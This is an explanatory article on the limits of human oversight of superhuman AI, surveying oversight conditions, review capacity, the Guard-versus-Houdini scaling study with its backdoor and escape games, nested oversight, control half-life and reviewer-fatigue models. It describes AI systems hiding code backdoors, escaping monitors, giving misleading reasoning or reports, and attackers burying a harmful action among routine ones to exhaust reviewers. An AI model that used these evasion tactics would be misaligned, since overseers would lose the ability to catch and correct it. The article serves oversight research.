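# Indicators of Superhuman AI and the Limits of Human Oversight

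## What human oversight requires and what "superhuman" means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies rely on it too, mostly by telling users to check what the system produces. Both assume that the overseer, meaning the person (or the trusted AI system acting for people) who supervises the system, can find and correct errors. The point at which a person nominally in charge can no longer do this depends partly on what oversight requires and partly on how far the system's abilities exceed those of the people supervising it.

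### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button on a factory robot gives the overseer this power only if it works, and they call a broken one a pseudo-option. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which risks are building up, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhausted people lack it, and a well-rested person may also lack it if their job is to watch a fleet of self-driving cars in which nothing ever happens. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk.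 A racist official who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other three conditions but still does not provide effective oversight.

Each condition is a matter of degree. How much is enough varies with the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that threshold open. They also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. It seems to follow that an overseer who lacks one of them cannot fairly be blamed when the system does damage, although organisations sometimes use such overseers as scapegoats.

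Whether a well-equipped overseer catches a particular error also depends on the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which a cue that something is going wrong has to reach the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. One of its examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. If the tool misses a bleed and the senior radiologist sees only the scans it flagged, the radiologist gets no cue and can't catch the error, however skilled they are. To intervene, an overseer also needs permission, expertise and an available action that addresses the risk without unacceptable downsides. A radiologist can easily correct one patient's report, but someone more senior has to decide whether to suspend the tool across a hospital.

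Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three possible standards for "effective" oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to identify faulty outputs and override them. Synergy, the most demanding, requires the person and system together to do better than either would alone. If a system were much stronger than its overseer, synergy would probably be the first standard to become unachievable, because most of the overseer's corrections would make the result worse.

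Sterz and colleagues do not include time among the four conditions, though they discuss it as something that can undermine them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists time as a main requirement, along with good evidence, the authority to intervene and some way to change what happens. The paper argues that without these, a reviewer's approval is mostly a formality. This is a good reason to be wary of any claim that a system is safe because a human approves its actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure what overseers detect, how well they intervene, whether the situation recovers, and how much time and mental effort this takes, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

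### Demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms to describe the amount of oversight. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs. *Oversight capacity* is how much the available people and tools could achieve. The *oversight gap* is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve. They may achieve less than capacity allows. The paper proposes metrics for the automation of AI research, but these terms apply to any supervised system.

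Suppose a company's AI systems write 200 code changes a day that call for human review. Four engineers could each review 30 properly, for a capacity of 120, but they have other work and review only 90. The gap is 200 − 90 = 110 reviews a day. The company could close 30 of those by freeing up the engineers' time, but the other 80 need more people or better tools. If the company then doubles the number of AI systems, demand rises to 400 and the gap to 310, even though the engineers are working just as carefully. A checking tool that doubled each engineer's speed would raise capacity to 240, but the gap would still be at least 160.

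Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without understanding the change does neither, so counting reviews overstates how much oversight took place.

More capable AI could widen or narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them around the clock, which employees would not tolerate. The systems might also make fewer mistakes than people, and they can help with the checking. But they produce more work per hour, their mistakes may be harder to see, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues treat the net effect as an open empirical question.

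### Four ways oversight can fail

The hardest cases involve *AI agents*, systems in which a language model carries out many steps towards a goal, such as running programs or moving files, without a person directing each one. The conditions above suggest four ways in which oversight of agents can fail: the overseer cannot understand the work; there is too much of it, or it comes too fast; the system's actions or reasoning stay hidden; or people lose the skill or authority to intervene.

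An overseer can fail to understand a system's work even when all of it is visible and there is no deadline. For example, a proof may use mathematics that the reviewer has never encountered. People in this position tend to judge by something easier to assess. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its automated tests. Of the four failures, this one is most closely tied to the system being better at the task than its overseer.

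Volume and speed can make oversight fail even when the overseer is more expert than the AI. When agents repeatedly ask for permission to proceed, users eventually stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds' warning may leave no time to understand a problem, and that an override button that works only for a split second hardly gives the overseer causal power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds the case of many agents and subagents interacting at superhuman speed and scale. The usual remedy is to reduce how much people have to review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that automated checks and tight permissions can limit what an agent does without approval, so that people need to review only the decisions that matter.

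That remedy assumes that the overseer can see what the agent is doing. Much current practice relies on the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A *monitor*, either a person or a second AI system, reads this text along with the agent's actions and looks for signs of trouble. The method works only to the extent that the text reflects what caused the behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the stated reasoning did not reflect the causes of an agent's actions, and other work on agents whose reports conceal failures. When the reasoning or reports mislead in this way, even an alert, competent overseer with a working stop button has no reason to press it.

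People who oversee automated systems can gradually lose the skills they need to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. This loss of skill has long been well documented in other industries, but their evidence on AI agents is thinner. It includes self-reports from programmers and early studies of people who write essays with AI, so the size of the effect on working overseers is still uncertain.

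Overseers can also lose the authority to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, and no rollback can retrieve a secret that an agent has already published. The same paper observes that oversight is costly and reduces the autonomy that makes agents worth deploying. Companies therefore have a standing incentive to cut back on oversight. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

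These failures reinforce one another. Reviewers who receive too many requests approve them inattentively, get no practice, and so understand less of the next request. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could shape the next system. None of the listed failures concerns fitting intentions. Overseers acting in bad faith are a real problem, but they are as much a problem with weak systems as with strong ones.

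### Superhuman at what, and by how much?

Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because it should do a job better than human experts, and then appoint human experts to oversee it. How much this matters depends on how much better the system is.

A system is *superhuman* at a task if it outperforms the best human experts. The term means little unless the task is named. In 2017, a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia from X-rays better than three of the four radiologists it was compared with, an impressive result that falls short of superhuman. Most such comparisons use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and a system that scores well may not do as well in real work.

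Chess is the clearest case because players have a common scale of strength. The *Elo rating*, devised by Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who leads by d points has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of about 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

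IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. Estimates put its rating at about 2850. The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2840 in March 2026, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), so Deep Blue would still give him a close match.

When the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, released version 11, they estimated that it could play the human champion on level terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. The program has kept improving since. Version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points on version 18, enough for an expected score of about 56% against it.

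The gap between Carlsen's Elo rating and a chess program's would mean very little, because an Elo rating is valid only within the pool of players who produced it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another, a difference of 264 points between two lists from the same group of testers. Subtracting Carlsen's 2840 from the higher figure would imply odds of more than 1,300 to 1, but the two ratings come from different pools. Once people stop winning, games against them can no longer measure how far ahead the machine is.

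Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about making advanced AI safe, divides the range into levels.

| Level | Ability relative to people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker, but capable of surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
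| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Matches exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above the human range, or wins in ways that people do not understand | Go in 2017 (first signs) |
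| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers in 2007 |

"Superhuman" has a stricter meaning here than usual. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player in 1997 but did not win every game, and Arbital dates superhuman chess to 2006.

The step from superhuman to efficient probably matters most for an overseer. Arbital suggests, tentatively, that until about 2016 a person working with a chess program could still compete with a program playing alone. That person would have lost every game without the program but could sometimes improve on its choice of move. Once a program is efficient, overruling it on one's own judgement only does harm. The overseer may still be able to check other things, such as whether a move is legal and who won. Chess has exact rules for both, unlike most of the work that people give to AI agents.

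The levels do not always follow the order of the table. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game isn't superhuman. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it has odd weak spots. The best Go programs have lost to tricks that would not work against a competent human player.

### Thresholds for the world at large

Forecasters usually want a threshold for AI as a whole, and a common one is *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encounter this short definition misunderstand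 it. Karnofsky's longer definition covers AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also covers AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages as of 2016, and AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition.

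The definition concerns effects, and it is deliberately looser than "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A system could be transformative through a few abilities and remain poor at everything else. It could also transform the economy while being well supervised. The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that, for reasons like these, none of the popular milestones marks the point at which people would lose control. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. Such agents would have the skills of outstanding chief executives, generals and statesmen: predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over years.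 They could be very bad at many other tasks and pay people to do them. The essay claims that once such an agent exists, people are safe only if its goals are compatible with theirs or if they can accurately model and enforce limits on what it can do.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that AI advisers would also improve the best human groups, so AI might become very powerful without ever overtaking them. The author accepted that this was possible in principle, but expected that AI agents could use most of the same aids. The second was that a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop, with no money, threatens nobody. The author replied that strategic ability in the intended sense includes an agent's situation, so an agent without the means to act does not count as strategically superhuman. That reply makes the concept more coherent but much harder to measure. The same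 model could fall below the threshold in one deployment and above it in another, depending on the money, permissions and contacts people have given it, even though its benchmark score would be the same in both.

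## Theoretical models of a weaker overseer and a stronger system

An overseer does not have to be as capable as the system it supervises, just as a chess arbiter does not have to play better than the programs. Theorists study how quickly an overseer's chance of success falls as the *capability gap* widens, meaning how much stronger the system is than its overseer at a given task. Some models treat oversight as a contest of ability, while others ignore ability and count how much work reaches the reviewer. Very few of the numbers in these models come from measurements of real oversight, so the models are mainly useful for working out which assumptions lead to which outcomes.

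### Oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model it as a game with two AI players and one winner. The *Houdini* tries to get away with something, and the *Guard*, typically the less capable of the two, tries to stop it.

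Every AI model receives two Elo ratings per game, one for its play as a Guard (E_G) and one for its play as a Houdini (E_H). Engels and colleagues pit all the Guards against all the Houdinis, record how often each side wins, and find the ratings that best fit the results. The Guard's chance of winning is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

This is the chess formula again, with the Guard and the Houdini as the two players.

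The next step is to connect skill in the game with general ability. For general ability, g, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that a model's rating in any particular game depends on g in three stretches:

- Up to some level g₁, the model is too weak to play properly and its game rating stays at a floor, E₁.
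- Between g₁ and g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁).
- From g₂ upwards, the model plays as well as the game allows and its rating stays at a ceiling, E₂.

The slope α is how many points of game rating a model gains for each extra point of general ability. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start evenly matched and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If α is 0.5, the Houdini gains 200 points in the game and the Guard's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. If α is 2, the Guard's chance drops to 1%. The same gap in general ability can therefore leave the Guard with a much better chance in one kind of oversight than in another.

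Engels and colleagues first tested the three-part curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can always win. The AI models wrote programs to play the game, and the models' ratings showed the expected floor, rise and ceiling. The ceiling began once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well, possibly because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like to read.

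### Four games and what they measured

The main experiments used up to 14 models and four games that stand in for real oversight problems.

In the party game Mafia, one player (the Houdini) is secretly the Mafia and removes a villager each night. The five villagers (the Guards) talk by day and vote to expel a suspect. In Debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) who cannot see the source material picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini tries to hide unwanted behaviour in a program and the Guard has to flag it. Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building artificial general intelligence, in which the company's AI tries to win trust and escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates five simulated months and rules on whether the AI escaped.

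| Game | Guards' ratings as general ability rises | Houdinis' ratings as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rise | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rise, more steeply than Houdinis' | Rise | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rise steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rise | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The rates for the other three games are far lower, but a random player would almost never win those. On these estimates, none of the four methods would work across a gap of 400 points.

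Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should have two properties: Guards start with an advantage at equal ability, and extra ability helps Guards more than Houdinis. Wargames has the second property but still comes last, presumably because the Guards start so far behind. Backdoor Code has only the first, so the Guards start ahead but lose their lead as both sides get stronger.

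The percentages are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. The tested models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so the success rates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. This assumes that no player reaches a ceiling, and the rates also assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

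There are also doubts about what the slopes mean. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. The steep slope therefore measures programming competence and gives little evidence about how well a stronger model could deceive a reviewer. In Wargames, the narrator's habits may partly explain the flat slope. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website. Narrating an escape is also a different skill from carrying one out. For debate, experiments with real judges are a more direct test.

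### Passing trust up a chain

If an overseer is too weak to supervise a much stronger system directly, a series of overseers might do it in stages. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model supervises one that is somewhat stronger. The stronger model then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system that people want to control. Many proposals for supervising superhuman AI depend on some version of this approach.

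Engels and colleagues ask how many steps are best. Let Δg be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and Δd the domain gap, meaning the final Houdini's lead over the first Guard in game rating. With n equal steps, each Guard faces a Houdini Δg/n points stronger in general ability. If both slopes equal 1, the Houdini's lead in each game is Δd − Δg + Δg/n. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

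P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δd − Δg + Δg/n)/400)]^(−n).

If a Houdini (the system being overseen) leads its Guard (the overseer) by 500 points in general ability but by only 300 in this game, then a Houdini with the same general ability as its Guard would be 200 points weaker in the game, giving the overseer the advantage.

| Steps | Houdini's lead in each game | Guard's chance in each game | Chance that every step succeeds |
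|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

In this example, dividing the gap into two steps works best, but it raises the chance of successful oversight only from 15% to 18%, which is still too low to be reassuring. Adding steps makes each one easier for the Guard but creates more chances to fail. However finely the gap is divided, the Guard's chance of winning a single game never exceeds 76%, the chance that a 200-point lead gives, so a long series of games will almost certainly include a loss.

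The benefit can be much larger in games that favour the overseer more. If the domain gap stays at 300 but the general gap is 1,000, one step still succeeds 15% of the time, while six steps succeed 76% of the time. The larger general gap helps because the final Houdini now needs 1,000 points of extra general ability to get the same 300-point lead, so at equal ability it would be 700 points behind. When the domain gap is at least as large as the general gap, the overseer has no advantage at equal ability for nested oversight to build on, so intermediate overseers don't help and a single step is best.

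The model's equations also leave out the difficult work of making a defeated Houdini trustworthy. A Houdini that loses its game becomes the trusted Guard of the next step, but catching a system trying to deceive is hardly a reason to trust it. In practice, developers would have to retrain it and then establish that the retraining had worked.

So far this is the risk for one attempt. If developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after time t is

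P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ),

where p is now the probability of failure in a round and τ is the time between rounds. Engels and colleagues define the *control half-life* as the time at which this chance falls to one half:

t½ = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p).

A 10% risk per round gives a half-life of about 6.6 rounds, which is about six and a half years if rounds are yearly and less than seven months if they are monthly. A 1% risk gives about 69 rounds. Slowing the sequence of new systems therefore lengthens the half-life in calendar time, even if oversight does not improve, provided that p stays the same. But p would probably rise, since each round involves a stronger system. If the risk were 10% in the first round and doubled each time, the chance of still being in control would be below one half after three rounds.

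### A race between oversight and capability

The Guard's ability can also improve through research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies how chance affects the timing of an AI-driven acceleration in AI research, but it includes a model of a race between AI capability, A, and oversight capability, S. The ratio S/A in this model is different from the capability ratio, which compares an AI system's score with that of human experts.

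In the model, AI systems do all the research. A fixed share θ of their labour goes to oversight and the rest to making AI more capable:

A′ = c A^(1−β) ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

S′ = c_S S^(1−β_S) (θkA)^(λ_S)

A′ and S′ are the speeds at which A and S grow. The exponent λ describes how much adding labour speeds up research, and β describes how quickly further progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Oversight research has its own versions of both exponents. The terms c, c_S and k are constants. If λ is greater than β, A reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equations must stop applying before that date.

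The long-run result depends on how λ_S − β_S, the figure for oversight, compares with λ − β. If it is smaller, S/A shrinks towards zero, and if it is larger, S/A grows without limit. In both cases, changing the share θ affects the timing and the intermediate values but not the eventual direction. θ determines where the ratio settles only when the two figures are exactly equal.

Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as illustrative values, a difference of 0.39. If oversight research responds to labour in the same way but gets harder faster, with β_S = 1.20, its difference is 0.20, and S/A falls toward zero whether oversight gets 5% of the labour or 50%. In the critical case, where every constant and exponent is the same for both kinds of research, S/A settles at (θ/(1 − θ))^(λ/β), where θ is oversight's share of the labour. That is about 0.05 for a 10% share and exactly 1 for an equal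 split. Small differences in the exponents therefore determine whether oversight's share of labour affects the long-run ratio, and nobody has good measurements of the exponents for oversight research.

Devoting labour to oversight is still worthwhile, as Li and colleagues say explicitly. Giving it half of the labour multiplies the time until the blow-up by about 2.6, because less labour goes to capabilities. Those extra months or years might matter more than how S/A behaves near the blow-up. Li and colleagues also say that using S/A to measure whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption. A modest S might be enough if checking is much easier than doing, as it is for a chess arbiter, while a constant ratio might not be enough if the harm from a single failure grows with A.

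Preventing AI capability from reaching infinity at a finite date doesn't by itself keep oversight level with it. Li and colleagues work through a case in which the share of labour diverted from capability research rises towards 100%, just fast enough to hold AI capability to exponential growth. Oversight research has much worse returns in this example, and oversight (S) still grows only as the square root of AI capability (A). When AI becomes a hundred times more capable, oversight improves about tenfold.

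All of this assumes that AI labour assigned to oversight improves it. In a model by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, this is the main uncertainty. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Cooperative labour improves the monitoring but also produces some uncooperative systems by accident. Uncooperative labour reproduces itself and finds ways to evade the monitors. The uncooperative pool starts at 5% of the total and, under the central estimates, settles at about 25%. Roughly three times as much monitoring would keep it below 10%.

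Effort therefore has a lasting effect in EleutherAI's model, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The results differ because the models treat growth differently. In EleutherAI's equations, monitoring and the problems it has to cover both grow in proportion to the labour behind them, which is close to assuming the critical case, where the share does matter. One of the many limitations EleutherAI lists is that its model counts all misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative pool ends up at around 1.5%.

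### More work than reviewers can handle

Other models deal with the volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) analyses institutions that must review whatever the public submits, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The review load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage every year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was initially.

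Adding capacity delays overload only for a limited time if the load keeps growing. Suppose the load grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay constant. Doubling the number of reviewers postpones the point where load exceeds capacity by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the remaining time, and stopping the growth removes the problem. The same would apply to the company with too many code changes to review if it kept adding AI systems faster than engineers or checking tools.

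Naito's argument depends heavily on review capacity growing by a fixed amount each year. If AI tools made reviewers' output grow by a percentage instead, the load would overtake it only if the load grew by a higher percentage. Naito replies that an AI checker also makes mistakes, so someone accountable has to check it. This is a fair reply in fields where no mechanical test can settle whether the work is right, and Naito limits the argument to those fields. It is much weaker for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Naito does not estimate the growth rates and describes the central inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

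Approval fatigue can make matters worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, considers a coding agent whose proposed actions first go through an automated guard. The guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low scores through and escalates the others to a human reviewer. Common sense suggests that escalating more is safer. Turan's reviewer, however, gets tired. After ℓ reviews, the chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

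r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th action and reaches its minimum at the 65th.

Turan ran this formula on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Eighty-three of the actions were dangerous enough to need at least a person's approval. The table shows the proportion of dangerous actions that got through.

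| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in each case, because harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let such an attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. A guard that escalated 26% of them resisted the attack until there were about 100 filler actions.

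Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve isn't fitted to data from real reviewers, and the formula doesn't account for breaks. Turan credits an earlier system, FALCON, with the idea of allowing for fatigue when deciding which cases to refer to a person. There is some evidence that review gets worse under pressure. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This supports the general idea that reviewers have limited capacity, but the research concerns time per case rather than tiredness, and it doesn't show what shape the fatigue curve should take.

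The result also depends on the guard being able to tell risky actions from routine ones. If the guard's scores were no better than chance, escalating everything would be the safest policy in Turan's model, because even the exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. An agent more capable than the guard could undermine the case for escalating fewer actions by making dangerous ones look routine.

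### Institutional checks that fail together

Societies usually combine several forms of oversight so that a failure in one does less damage. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues from political theory that this protection depends on overseers and those they oversee having roughly comparable minds.

Rost's clearest example is a central bank. Its reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its officials, compare inflation with the target and replace the leadership. If one check is weak, the others still work. If an AI system far more capable than any human institution had a similar role, legislators could not follow its reasoning, judge its answers, or tell whether it deserved to be replaced or whether the replacement had worked. All of these checks require some ability to evaluate the system independently, so losing that ability weakens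 them all at once.

How much additional checks help depends on whether they miss the same problems. Three checks that each miss 20% of serious problems will together miss 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same ones.

Rost considers the objection that the conclusion is circular, since a superhuman governor is bound to fail standards designed for human government. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed verdicts on existing institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. This answers only part of the objection, because those institutions all consist of people or use fairly simple tools. Rost also allows that better methods for inspecting AI systems might restore some of the checks, if the systems' reasoning is hidden rather than beyond human understanding. The argument is conceptual and does not specify the capability gap at which the checks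 would start to fail together, but it is a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of several safeguards as if they were independent.

### Which conclusions survive weaker assumptions

The Guards and Houdinis model assumes that ability falls on a single scale, that steps are independent, and that adversaries act on instructions. Other models share some of these assumptions, but their conclusions depend on them to different degrees.

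Many of these models measure ability on a single scale. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, gives a judge and two AI consultants one capability number each, and accuracy always rises with that number. Li and colleagues likewise reduce everything that goes into oversight to a single quantity, S. Real systems have more uneven abilities, like the Go programs that lose to simple tricks. If a Guard is unusually good at spotting deception but otherwise mediocre, the gap in general ability is a poor guide to its chances, and the four success rates at 400 points mean very little. The trade-off between easier steps and more steps still holds, because it needs only ratings in the game itself. Naito's and Turan's main results also hold, because they don't use a scale of AI ability.

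Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. In the example with a general gap of 500, two steps that each succeed 43% of the time would both succeed 18% of the time if they were independent, but 43% of the time if they always succeeded or failed together. In the latter case, three steps would give 55% and four 61%, so two would no longer be the best number. Under any kind of dependence, a chain cannot be more reliable than its weakest step.

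Each step of oversight is also less reliable when the overseer and the system it checks share weaknesses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI checker then tends to miss exactly the errors that the other system makes, so measured oversight can look stable while real errors accumulate. A Guard and a Houdini trained in similar ways might have this problem, and ratings from games on other kinds of task would not reveal it.

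The control half-life assumes that p is known and constant and that rounds are independent. Suppose instead that people's method has an even chance of never failing and an even chance of failing in 20% of rounds, and they don't know which is true. The risk in the first round is still 10%, but the chance of keeping control never falls to one half, so there is no half-life. The formula is right that a small risk adds up over repeated rounds, but people shouldn't use a figure such as 6.6 rounds for planning without evidence that the risk is the same each time.

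The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to deceive or escape. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained to do so, but many of the models they tested were proprietary, so they could not retrain them. A trained adversary might be much better at the game. This casts most doubt on the encouraging findings, such as the flat Houdini ratings in Debate and Wargames, because greater general ability might help a model that had been trained for the task. The experiment also did not allow for debaters cooperating to mislead the judge.

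Removing the adversary does not guarantee safety either. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves that an agent that gains from acting more independently cannot make its human overseer worse off by doing so, but only if their incentives are linked in a particular mathematical way and asking for help carries a penalty for the agent. Naito's queue would overflow even if every submission were honest, and Turan's reviewer would tire even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone.

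## The capability ratio and the model of human skill loss behind it

The models discussed so far treat the overseer's ability as fixed, as growing through research or as worsening with tiredness. It could also decline because people who hand work to an AI system stop practising that work. The gap would then widen as the system improves and the overseer loses skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this loss of skill and propose the *capability ratio* as a sign of when it becomes severe. They put the danger point at about 0.85, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had already reached in March 2023. Numerical warning signs for oversight are rare, so the origin of this one is worth checking.

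### Calculating the ratio

The ratio for a domain d, such as medicine or law, is

K_d = S_AI / S_human,

where S_AI is the AI system's benchmark score in that domain and S_human is the score of human experts. Park and colleagues count any result above 1 as exactly 1, then take the plain average across domains. They use four tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (experts score 89.8%); HumanEval, a set of short programming problems (100%); the US medical licensing exam (87%); and the US bar exam (90%).

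For GPT-4 the average is (0.96 + 0.67 + 1.00 + 0.83) / 4 = 0.865, which they report as 0.86.

| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | Medical exam | Bar exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 (June 2024) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
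| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

These models are all several generations old, so the series is now mainly of historical interest. By April 2025, the ratio was already close to its maximum.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model follows two quantities that range from 0 to 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. They change over time as follows:

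(1) dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

(2) dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term of equation 1 represents learning, at a rate set by α. The factor (1 − D) appears because people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. The factor (H + ε) makes learning faster for those who already know something, and the small constant ε, usually 0.01, lets complete beginners start learning through education or training. The factor (1 − H) slows learning near mastery. The last term represents forgetting, which increases with the forgetting rate β, existing skill and the share of work delegated.

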